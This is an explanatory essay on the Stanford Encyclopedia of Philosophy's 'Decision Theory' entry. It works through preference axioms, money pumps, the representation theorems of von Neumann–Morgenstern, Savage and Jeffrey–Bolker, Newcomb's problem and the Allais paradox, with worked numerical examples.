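# The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Decision Theory" entry by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson

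## The entry and the notion of preference it starts from

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices, from a commuter's choice between a bus and a taxi to a government's choice of climate policy. Descriptive decision theory studies how people actually choose, and normative decision theory studies how they ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) is a reference article on the normative side, by Katie Steele of the Australian National University and H. Orri Stefánsson of Stockholm University. They ask what conditions the preferences of an agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) must meet in any situation for the agent to count as rational. This deliberately thin idea of rationality leaves aside whether the agent wants sensible things or has good evidence for her beliefs. Someone who wants only bottle tops may therefore count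 as rational. Even a wise and generous person fails the test if her preferences are circular, for example if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The orthodox answer is expected utility theory. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how desirable she finds it. She multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, adds up the results for each option, and prefers the option with the largest total. R. A. Briggs gives an example in a companion entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. With an umbrella she stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 to her in any weather. Without one she gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. That is less than 5, so she should take the umbrella. Steele and Stefánsson start with preferences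 because they look to the structure of preferences to explain where these utilities come from and why anyone should combine them in this way.

### Versions and companion entries

Steele and Stefánsson first published "Decision Theory" on 16 December 2015 and last substantively revised it on 20 August 2025. The list of challenges to expected utility theory changed a good deal in between, so people who cite the entry from different years may have read different things. The encyclopedia archives the old versions.

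The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* began that list in spring 2016 with "causal anomalies", cases in which an act is a sign of a good outcome without helping to bring it about. It had no subsection on unawareness (roughly, the problem of possibilities the agent has not thought of) or on catastrophic risk. By the winter 2020 archive, Steele and Stefánsson (2020) had added a subsection on unawareness and dropped the one on causal anomalies. They probably made this change in the 2020 revision, since the unawareness subsection in that archive cites work from 2020. They added the subsection on catastrophic risk only in the 2025 revision.

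Steele and Stefánsson dropped the causal problem because they lacked space and it is treated thoroughly elsewhere in the encyclopedia, not because they changed their minds. They call it a "major omission".

By 2020, the entry had also dropped a subsection on the limits of expected utility theory. That subsection, present in the 2016 text, centered on a regress that Michael Resnik had pointed out. To use the theory to choose a holiday, you first need a list of the available options and their possible outcomes. Choosing that list also looks like a decision, so you would need the theory to make it, which would require another list, and so on without end. Steele and Stefánsson replied that the regress may not arise, because it is unclear what utility function could rank one description of a problem against another. They also replied that every normative model takes its initial description of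 the world as given. In 2020 the entry still raised a related worry, that with enough freedom in describing options, any preferences can look rational.

Steele and Stefánsson can leave a lot out because other entries cover it. Briggs's entry defends expected utility theory with representation theorems, which prove that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. It also gives long-run arguments, which hold that maximising expected utility is profitable over many repetitions. Steele and Stefánsson build on the theorems and don't use the long-run arguments.

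Lara Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the rivals of expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is the best survey of the objections to that theory. Buchak divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them, and treats four challenges as attacks on one or more of these parts: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Buchak developed one of the best-known rival theories, but the survey is useful whichever side one takes.

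The current text refers readers to the entry on causal decision theory for the causal problem, and to the entry on imprecise probabilities for agents whose evidence supports no single probability. For infinite cases, it refers them to Briggs and to the entry on the St. Petersburg paradox. In that paradox, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays you 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected winnings, and the sum is infinite. Supposing that extra dollars matter less and less to you can avoid the paradox, but it returns if the prizes are in units of utility instead of dollars.

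Buchak also describes the Petrograd game, which pays one dollar more than St. Petersburg however the coin falls. Petrograd is obviously better, yet both games have the same infinite expectation. To fix this, Mark Colyvan proposes taking the difference in utility between the two games for each way the coin can fall, weighting it by its probability, and adding up the results. If each dollar adds one unit of utility, the total favours Petrograd by 1. This is the sort of "relative expectation theory" that Steele and Stefánsson mention but do not discuss.

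### Preference, Completeness and Transitivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes preference to be a comparison between options, or prospects, which can be anything an agent might find more or less desirable, such as a car, a holiday or a state of the whole world. The basic relation is weak preference, written A ≼ B, which means that the agent holds B to be at least as preferable as A. Strict preference and indifference are defined from it. The agent strictly prefers B to A, written A ≺ B, when A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not. She is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when both hold.

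One case remains, in which neither holds. The entry speaks here of incomparable options, and a common name for the case is a preferential gap. The first of the entry's two basic axioms rules it out:

- **Completeness.** For any options A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- **Transitivity.** For any options A, B and C, if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.

A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, since in both cases the agent has no favourite. The 2016 and 2020 texts illustrate the difference with a choice between a career as a dancer (D) and a career as a doctor in remote regions (M). Suppose you cannot say which you prefer. Now add a little to the dancer's pay and call the result D+. If you were indifferent between D and M, you would have to prefer D+ to M. M ≼ D and D ≼ D+ give M ≼ D+ by Transitivity. D+ ≼ M cannot also hold, because together with M ≼ D it would give D+ ≼ D, and the raise would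 be no improvement. So M ≺ D+. Many people would still be unable to say whether they prefer D+ or M, which means that they had a gap between D and M and were not indifferent.

How reasonable Completeness is depends on what is being compared. Steele and Stefánsson find it reasonable enough when all the options are investment portfolios, but much less so when the comparison is between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

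It depends even more on what a preference is. According to revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, preferences merely represent what the agent chooses or is disposed to choose. The theory appeals to economists partly because they can observe behaviour and are wary of talk about desires that goes beyond it. Completeness then follows automatically. Someone offered the two contracts will sign one of them or, if she can, walk away, which is simply a third option. Whatever she takes counts as at least as preferable as what she left, and since she cannot avoid ending up with one of the options, her preferences have no gaps.

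Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that one option is more desirable than another. Such a judgment explains a choice, so it cannot be the choice itself. (Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended revealed preference, at least for empirical economics.) If preferences are judgments, Completeness is doubtful, because a person may have no judgment about how two options compare. She will still sign a contract if she must, perhaps by tossing a coin, but we learn little from her signature about how she ranks dancing against medicine. Many philosophers add that rationality constrains only the judgments a person holds and never requires her to form one.

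Reading preference as choice guarantees Completeness, but it can also make reasonable choices violate Transitivity. Suppose that on Monday our undecided person takes the doctor's job over the better-paid dancing job, and on Tuesday she takes the ordinary dancing job over the doctor's job. Neither choice looks foolish in someone who has no view on how the two careers compare. Read as preferences, though, they amount to D+ ≼ M and M ≼ D. Transitivity then requires D+ ≼ D, but she would never take the lower pay over the higher for the same work. The example shows one way to reach the conclusion in the subtitle of a 2001 paper by Michael Mandler, whom the entry cites on this question: "Rationality Implies Completeness or Transitivity but Not Both".

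### Coherent extendibility

Even if rationality does not require complete preferences, it might still constrain incomplete ones. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require preferences to be "coherently extendible", meaning that it must be possible to fill in the missing comparisons without violating any genuine requirement of rationality, especially Transitivity. The agent does not have to actually fill them in.

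The undecided person passes the test, which requires only one consistent completion of her preferences. Her only firm judgment is D ≺ D+, so M can go below both dancing jobs, level with D, between the two, level with D+, or above both, which gives five consistent completions.

As an example of failure, suppose someone judges W ≺ X, X ≺ Y, Y ≺ Z and Z ≺ W, and has never compared W with Y or X with Z. Her judgments contain no cycle of three options, but she can't consistently rank Y against W. Ranking Y below W conflicts with W ≺ X ≺ Y, and ranking it level with or above W conflicts with Y ≺ Z ≺ W. No completion exists, so her judgments are already inconsistent with each other.

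Extendibility is also less demanding than the Transitivity axiom in one respect. Taken literally, the axiom requires anyone who holds A ≼ B and B ≼ C to hold A ≼ C as well, so a person who holds the first two but has never compared A with C violates it. The 2016 text had the same formal axiom as today's, but its explanation in words said only that A cannot then be strictly preferred to C, a condition she satisfies. Later versions changed the explanation to match the axiom. The two wordings differ only for agents whose preferences violate Completeness.

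The demand seems most natural when a gap in an agent's preferences is a comparison she has not yet made. It is harder to motivate for someone who thinks that dancing and medicine are permanently incomparable. She thinks every completion of her preferences would be a mistake, so it is unclear why it should matter to her that they could be completed. The obvious answer is that extendibility tests whether the judgments she does hold conflict, and the possible completions are only a means of carrying out that test.

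### Three cars

Transitivity has its own critics. In the entry's example, a buyer compares three cars, each time attending to whichever feature stands out. She compares A and B on speed, and B is at least as fast. She compares B and C on safety, and C is at least as safe. She compares A and C on beauty, and we can suppose that A is much prettier. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, with A ≼ B, B ≼ C and C ≺ A.

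Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), is among those who see no reason why preferences like these should obey Transitivity. If the considerations that matter depend on which two options the buyer is comparing, the buyer has made three comparisons on different grounds, and the resulting preferences need not be transitive.

John Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that Transitivity is part of what "better than" means, so if a rational preference is a judgment about which option is better, rational preferences must be transitive. In the car example, Broome would say that the comparison either changes how the buyer sees a car or changes nothing about it. If it changes how she sees the car, the descriptions should say so, and she is really dealing with six options, such as car A seen beside B and car A seen beside C. Her three judgments then concern three pairs with no option in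 common, so they don't form a circle. If the comparison changes nothing, a car's desirability should not depend on which car it is compared with, and she ought to rank all three consistently.

I think Broome's view is more convincing for cars. A buyer who looks only at speed has not yet decided which of two cars she prefers overall, and once she weighs speed, safety and looks together for each car, her preferences should no longer form a circle. This does not refute Temkin, who can reject the premise that each car has an overall value fixed before the comparison.

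The first horn of Broome's dilemma also has a problem, which Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge when they discuss rational desire. If we may split options whenever preferences seem cyclic, nobody can ever violate Transitivity, so it gives no guidance. Broome's solution is to allow splitting only when the outcomes differ in a way that a person may reasonably care about.

### The money pump

A more practical defence of Transitivity is based on what happens when the buyer starts to trade. The entry traces an early argument of this sort to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955. The argument assumes that if you find X at least as desirable as Y, you should be happy to give up Y for X. Suppose the buyer owns car A and has $1,000 in the bank.

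1. A dealer offers B for A. She holds that A ≼ B, so she accepts. She has B and $1,000.
2. The dealer offers C for B. She holds that B ≼ C, so she accepts. She has C and $1,000.
3. The dealer offers A for C plus $100. She strictly prefers A to C, and we suppose by enough to be worth $100 to her, so she accepts. She has A and $900.

She ends up with what she started with, minus $100, even though she followed her own preferences at each step. After ten rounds, her account is empty. By her own standards, she is worse off than if she had never traded, and the argument is meant to show that something is wrong with preferences that lead to this result.

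The word "happy" in the assumption matters. If she is merely indifferent between A and B, she may trade, but she has no reason to, and she could stop the money pump by refusing. If every preference in the cycle is strict, the dealer can avoid this problem by charging a small fee at every step. The assumption also ties preference firmly to choice, and a defender of the judgment reading has to accept that tie before the argument can start.

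A buyer who foresees the offers is harder to exploit. She reasons backwards that if she accepts C at the second step, she will then pay $100 to swap it for A, and so end up with A and $100 less. She thinks B is at least as good as A, so presumably she prefers B to A with $100 less, though this inference itself relies on Transitivity. If so, she keeps B and the dealer makes nothing. The simple pump thus works against agents who consider each offer separately, and its defenders have had to design more sophisticated ones. The entry refers to Johan Gustafsson's work, including the book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

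The pump also doesn't cover every violation of Transitivity. Steele and Stefánsson move straight from "you violate Transitivity" to a case in which C ≺ A, but that step needs Completeness. An agent who must rank every pair, and who does not hold A ≼ C, has to hold C ≺ A, so she will make the third trade. An agent with no view on A and C has no such preference, and her judgments give her no reason to pay the $100. So this pump supports only a ban on cyclic preferences, which is close to what coherent extendibility already required. The case for Completeness partly depends on whether a different series of trades can exploit an agent with no view on A and C.

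Steele and Stefánsson do not claim to have settled any of this. For the rest of the entry, they place no limit on how varied options can be and treat preference as a judgment of comparative desirability. They also assume both axioms, but single out completeness as the one to reconsider.

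## From preferences to expected utility: three representation theorems

If your preferences are complete and transitive and you have finitely many options, you can give each option a number so that A ≼ B exactly when A's number is no greater than B's. Such an assignment is called an ordinal utility function. It records only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order work equally well, and you can't use it to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

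A cardinal utility function also represents how far apart the options are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring these distances with lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure where Bangkok lies between the other two by finding the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that you would find exactly as good as Bangkok for sure. If a 5 percent chance were enough, you would consider Bangkok barely better than Amsterdam. If you need a chance of 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the lottery's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, and so is Bangkok's. If we instead set Amsterdam's at 1 and Cardiff's at 5, Bangkok's is 4.

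The two scales carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. You can change the zero point and the unit (here, multiplying by 4 and adding 1) without losing any of it, so decision theorists call cardinal utility "unique up to positive linear transformation". The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales. But the ratio of two utilities is meaningless, since Cardiff is "five times as good" as Amsterdam only on the 1-to-5 scale.

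For the same reason, you can't compare these numbers between people. Suppose a friend ranks the cities as you do and is also indifferent at 3/4, and one of you can go to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok. On the 0-to-1 scale, your utilities add up to 1.75 whoever goes to Cardiff. But the 1-to-5 scale fits your friend's preferences equally well. If we use it for her and keep the 0-to-1 scale for you, the total is 5 + 0.75 = 5.75 if she goes to Cardiff and 4 + 1 = 5 if you do, though neither of you has changed your preferences. She may love Cardiff while you merely dislike it less than the other cities, and your choices between lotteries wouldn't reveal that difference.

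### Von Neumann and Morgenstern

The holiday measurement took for granted that you value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify that assumption. Write {pA, (1−p)C} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. To Completeness and Transitivity they add two axioms:

- **Continuity.** If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B.
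- **Independence.** If A ≼ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}.

Continuity guarantees that the question about Bangkok has an answer. Independence lets you ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. (The Allais paradox is the best-known case against it.)

The theorem concerns all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if she can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function u, meaning that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function u is unique up to positive linear transformation.

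Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Independence holds, for example, because mixing A and B with C multiplies both of their utilities by p and adds the same amount, (1−p) × u(C), to each, which cannot reverse their order.

The other direction, that the axioms guarantee an expected utility representation, is the surprising one. Give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst 0. By Continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between those two, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Suppose Cardiff is best, Amsterdam is worst, and Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If you face an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, then by Independence you can replace Bangkok with that equally good lottery. You then have a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The expected utility of the original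 lottery is also 0.5 × 0.75 = 3/8. Any lottery can be reduced in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

The proof requires a strict preference to stay strict after mixing when p is above zero, but the entry's wording of Independence omits this. Someone could find all lotteries with any chance of Cardiff, however small, equally good and better than Amsterdam for sure. She would satisfy all four axioms as the entry words them, but she would not be maximising expected utility, which would rank an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam strictly between the certainty of each. The usual textbook version of Independence rules out her preferences.

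The theorem takes probabilities as given. These can be objective chances or, as Johanna Thoma points out in a handbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*, the agent's own degrees of belief, so long as we already know them.

### Savage

A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit isn't given the odds, as she would be in a lottery with stated probabilities. Even if she has good weather statistics, she must judge whether they apply today. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) deals with such cases by deriving both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

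Savage distinguishes states (ways the world might be, outside the agent's control), outcomes (what she ultimately cares about) and acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Buchak, in her chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, uses Savage's example of a cook with a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking it into the omelet is the act that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. The value of an act f is

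U(f) = Σ u(f(sᵢ)) × P(sᵢ),

where P(sᵢ) is the agent's probability for state sᵢ and u(f(sᵢ)) is the utility of what f yields in that state.

Savage derives probabilities from preferences between bets. If someone would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on it landing tails, for the same prize, and the coin matters to her only because of the prize, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage used this preference to define "more likely". To get numbers, we can compare her bet on rain with bets on a coin she considers fair. If she would rather bet on rain than on two heads in a row, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, her probability for rain lies between 1/4 and 3/4. More tosses narrow the range, until only one number fits all her preferences.

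For this to work, her preferences have to satisfy six axioms:

- **P1, Ordering.** Her preferences are complete and transitive.
- **P2, the Sure Thing Principle.** When she compares two acts, she ignores the states in which they have the same outcome.
- **P3, State Neutrality.** Her ranking of outcomes does not depend on which state is actual.
- **P4.** Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
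- **P5.** She is not indifferent between everything.
- **P6, Non-atomicity.** She can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing what an act yields in any one of them never upsets a given strict preference.

If she satisfies all six axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to positive linear transformation, relative to which she ranks acts by U. P5 and P6 ensure there are enough preferences to measure, and nobody would call a person irrational merely for lacking them. Someone who is indifferent between everything may still think rain is more likely than snow. By Savage's definition she would have no such opinion, which is one reason to doubt that the definition captures what belief is.

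The Sure Thing Principle has the same role as Independence. Take four acts, an event E, and outcomes W, X, Y and Z:

| Act | E | not E |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

If f ≼ g, then f′ ≼ g′. Replacing Z with W makes no difference, because in each pair both acts yield it.

Steele and Stefánsson think Savage's theory has an internal problem, apart from any counterexamples to its axioms. Suppose you are choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome "I drink lemonade" violates State Neutrality. The remedy is to use a more detailed outcome, "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. It is hard to see how anyone could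 have a preference about that, or why rationality would require one. More detailed outcomes make State Neutrality more plausible, but they also produce more of these impossible assignments. James Dreier has argued that the problem matters less than it seems, but the theorem's proof doesn't work without these assignments.

The other trouble concerns acts that affect the probabilities of states. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for someone who enjoys smoking and wonders whether to quit:

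| Act | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 100 | 20 |
| Quit | 90 | 10 |

Smoking has a utility 10 higher than quitting in each column. Savage's formula uses the same probability of a long life for both acts, so smoking's expected utility is 10 higher whatever that probability is. The formula therefore recommends smoking, which is bad advice if smoking shortens lives. Suppose the chance of a long life is 0.5 if she smokes and 0.8 if she quits.

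With these chances the Sure Thing Principle fails too. Suppose a long life is worth 90 whether or not she smokes, while a short life is still worth 20 if she smokes and 10 if she quits. The principle requires her to ignore the long-life outcome, because it is the same for both acts, and so to prefer smoking. Yet quitting makes a long life more likely, and its expected value is 74, against 55 for smoking. If a long life were worth 0 to her either way, smoking would have the higher expected value, 10 against 2. Her preference therefore reasonably depends on the value of the outcome that the two acts share, which the principle forbids.

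Savage would instead describe the states by how her body responds to smoking. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that she will live long whatever she does, a 0.3 chance that she will live long only if she quits, and a 0.2 chance that she will die early regardless. Smoking is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, and quitting 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. Smoking is no longer better in every state, since in the second it yields 20 and quitting yields 90.

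That solves the smoker's problem, but to choose these states, we already had to know which states she believes are independent of her acts. This is a problem for the theory because Savage meant to derive her beliefs from her preferences.

### Jeffrey and Bolker

Richard Jeffrey's theory, from 1965, has none of these difficulties. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, things that can be true or false. An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. (Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, object that a person deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to her own acts.) The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true:

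Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p, so the smoker can use the natural description of her problem. Smoking scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, and quitting scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. She can also divide the possibilities more finely, say by decade of death, and get the same totals if she values each part correctly. She doesn't need a view about drinking lemonade in hot weather on a cold day, because she ranks only propositions that she gives some probability.

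Jeffrey needs no Sure Thing Principle. Besides Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity, the theory has two axioms about propositions that cannot both be true:

- **Averaging.** If p ≼ q, then "p or q" ranks no lower than p and no higher than q, and conversely.
- **Impartiality.** Suppose p ∼ q, and r is incompatible with both and not equally good. If "p or r" ∼ "q or r", the same holds for every other such r.

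Averaging is hard to reject. The news that you have won either a bicycle or a car should be no worse than news of the bicycle and no better than news of the car. Impartiality is in effect a test of whether p and q are equally probable. Suppose both have desirability 0, r has desirability 10 and probability 0.1, and p and q have probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. Then "p or r" has desirability 5 and "q or r" only 2.5, because q is more probable than p and so has more weight in the average. If you were indifferent between the two mixtures, p and q would be equally probable, and you should remain indifferent when r is replaced by another proposition. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom has little appeal of its own, writing "The axiom is there because we need it".

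The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem. It concerns an agent's preferences over the possible propositions in a suitably rich set, one in which every possible proposition divides into finer ones. If these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy Averaging and Impartiality, then some probability function and some desirability function represent the agent as maximising desirability.

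These functions are less unique than Savage's. Suppose an agent gives a dry weekend probability 0.4 and desirability 1.5, and a wet one 0.6 and −1, for an average of 0. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + Des/2 and divide its desirability by the same amount. This gives a dry weekend probability 0.7 and desirability 0.86, and a wet one 0.3 and −2. The average is still 0, and all propositions keep their order, provided that none had a desirability of −2 or below. So the same preferences fit both a person who expects a wet weekend and one who expects a dry one. The only exception is an agent whose preferences are unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good or how bad things can get. The entry's 2016 text omitted this exception.

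Economists who accept only what preferences reveal find this unwelcome, and Steele and Stefánsson suggest it may be why those economists have largely ignored Jeffrey. James Joyce thinks Jeffrey was right that reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to fix a person's beliefs. To get a unique probability function, Joyce adds axioms about which propositions the agent thinks more likely, while Richard Bradley extends the agent's preferences to "if … then" propositions.

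### The causal objection

Quitting scored 74 because long life is more probable given that she quits. That is a good reason to quit if smoking causes early death. But before scientists had established the link with lung cancer, interested parties suggested that a common cause might produce both the cancer and the disposition to smoke. Suppose a common cause of this kind explained early death in general, so that nothing she does now affects how long she will live. Quitters would still live longer on average, and the conditional probabilities could still be 0.5 and 0.8, in which case Jeffrey's formula would still favour quitting by 74 to 60. But if her chance of a long life is 0.65 whether or not she quits, smoking is worth 72 and quitting 62.

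Causal decision theorists conclude that Jeffrey's formula uses the wrong probability. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replace the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would come about if the agent performed the act. The revised formula again recommends quitting if smoking causes the harm, but it recommends smoking if a common cause produces both the smoking and the harm.

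A defender of Jeffrey can reply that a smoker who notices her craving already has the bad news, so she learns nothing more by lighting up. This reply may well work for smoking, but it is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. On the usual reading, Jeffrey's formula favours taking only the closed box, since doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there. Causal theorists take both, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and the open box adds $1,000 in either case. People who take only the closed box do end up richer, but causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and the dispute remains open. Buchak notes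 that Savage's theory is in effect causal, provided the states are independent of the acts.

### Do the theorems reveal beliefs and desires?

All three theorems show that we can describe an agent with certain preferences as maximising expected utility. They do not show that the numbers in the description are her actual degrees of belief and strengths of desire. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the analogy of a cash machine, which we can describe as a tireless human bank teller even though it isn't one.

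Lyle Zynda made the gap precise in 2000 by describing an agent who has the preferences of an expected utility maximiser but beliefs that break the laws of probability. To illustrate, suppose the walker in Briggs's umbrella example, who put the chance of rain at 0.6, has a companion with the same utilities. The companion measures her confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, with 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain. To score an option, she multiplies each utility by her confidence, adds up the results, and subtracts the sum of the utilities. Taking the umbrella (5 in any weather) scores 55 − 10 = 45, and leaving it (0 in rain, 10 otherwise) scores 46 − 10 = 36. These scores are nine times the first walker's expected utilities of 5 and 4. The same is true for every option, so the two walkers always agree about what to do.

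*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by Edward Elliott, addresses whether they are in different states of mind or in one state written in two notations. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda holds that only the order is real, so although the walker thinks rain more likely than not, no fact about her corresponds to 0.6. They object that we could then no longer say that she thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that she is more confident than her friend.

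People who take the numbers to be mere descriptions are often called constructivists, and Savage presented his own theory in this spirit. Their view has the advantages of requiring no access to hidden quantities in the head and of summarising an enormous number of preferences with a single pair of functions. But if utility is whatever the theorem assigns, people have utilities to maximise only if they satisfy the axioms, and then they maximise expected utility automatically. The theory can therefore only advise them to obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg add that the theorem then contributes nothing to the argument, since we had to assume the axioms to begin with. This seems too harsh, because someone who finds the axioms plausible one at a time may be surprised to learn what they jointly commit her to.

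Realists hold that degrees of belief and desire exist independently of the theorem and explain our preferences. They can therefore criticise a person for choosing badly given her own beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg's example is Jones, who most wants to drink the fine whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. If the rest of his preferences fit a puritan's utilities, he violates no axiom, and only someone who thinks he really desires the whisky can say what has gone wrong.

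The realist, however, has to explain why the numbers in the theorem should match people's actual degrees of belief and desire. It looks doubtful that they do for most people. Many will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer, which is hard to reconcile with maximising expected utility. There is almost no evidence either way about people who satisfy every axiom, because no such person is known. And if the realist makes the match true by definition, her view becomes a form of constructivism.

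She does better to argue for expected utility independently. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with probabilities and utilities and builds up from dominance, roughly the idea that you should prefer an option that is better however things turn out. Joyce is also a realist, but in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his 1999 book, he holds that no decision theory is complete without a representation theorem, because it shows how the overall demand to maximise expected utility constrains particular beliefs and desires.

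Part of the quarrel arises because people use one theorem both to measure belief and desire and to justify claims about what they should be like. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, separates these two problems and complains that decision theorists rarely do so. The theorems are much better suited to measurement. If you weigh risks by expected utility, your answer about the Cardiff lottery locates Bangkok three quarters of the way up your scale. Whether you ought to weigh them that way depends on the axioms, or on some argument that doesn't rely on preferences.

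## Cases that count against expected utility theory

### The Allais paradox

Independence is hard to deny in the abstract, but many people violate it when they choose between actual lotteries. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In Steele and Stefánsson's version, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and your prize depends on its number and the lottery you chose.

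| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

When offered L₁ or L₂, many people choose L₂, because it guarantees $2,400 and a chance of another $100 isn't worth even a 1 percent risk of getting nothing. When offered L₃ or L₄, many of the same people choose L₃. They will probably win nothing either way, so they may as well try for the bigger prize.

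No utility function fits both choices. Preferring L₂ to L₁ requires

u(2400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400).

Subtracting 0.66u(2400) from both sides leaves

0.34u(2400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500).

Preferring L₃ to L₄ requires

0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(0) > 0.34u(2400) + 0.66u(0),

and subtracting 0.66u(0) leaves the same inequality the other way round. It makes no difference how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes L₁ ($2,409 against $2,400) and L₃ ($825 against $816), and a more cautious expected utility maximiser takes L₂ and L₄. The theory allows both of these patterns, but not L₂ with L₃.

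The table also shows why that pattern violates Independence. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever lottery you choose, and without that column L₁ is identical to L₃ and L₂ to L₄. Savage at first made the common choices in a similar problem, then laid out the prizes by ticket and decided he had made a mistake, but many people see the same table and don't change their minds.

### Redescribing the outcomes

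Broome replies that the table leaves out something people care about. If you turn down a certain $2,400 and then win nothing, you may feel a regret that you wouldn't feel after losing with L₃. We can write the bad outcome of L₁ as "$0 + δ", where δ stands for the extra regret or risk. L₁ and L₃ then differ even when the last column is ignored, so Independence no longer requires the two choices to match.

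For someone whose utility is otherwise equal to dollars, δ must be below −900 for L₁ to rank below L₂, since it affects only one ticket in a hundred and has to cancel a $9 advantage. That is a lot of regret, though someone who values extra money less as she gets richer would need less. The regret also has to come from giving up a certainty, and not just from missing out on $2,400, because someone who chose L₃ over L₄ and sees that she drew ticket 1 has missed out on $2,400 too.

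This move has the same problem as splitting the three cars. It would excuse any violation of the theory, so the theory would rule out no preferences.

One answer is to restrict the descriptions. The restriction can be empirical. We look for the simplest account that fits a person's preferences as a whole, so we shouldn't attribute to her a dread of regret that shows up in only one choice. The restriction can also be normative, like Broome's limit on splitting the cars. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have built a framework that can make such restrictions explicit. They represent preferences as depending on properties of the option, of its relation to the context, or of the context, and one can argue about which properties are legitimate reasons.

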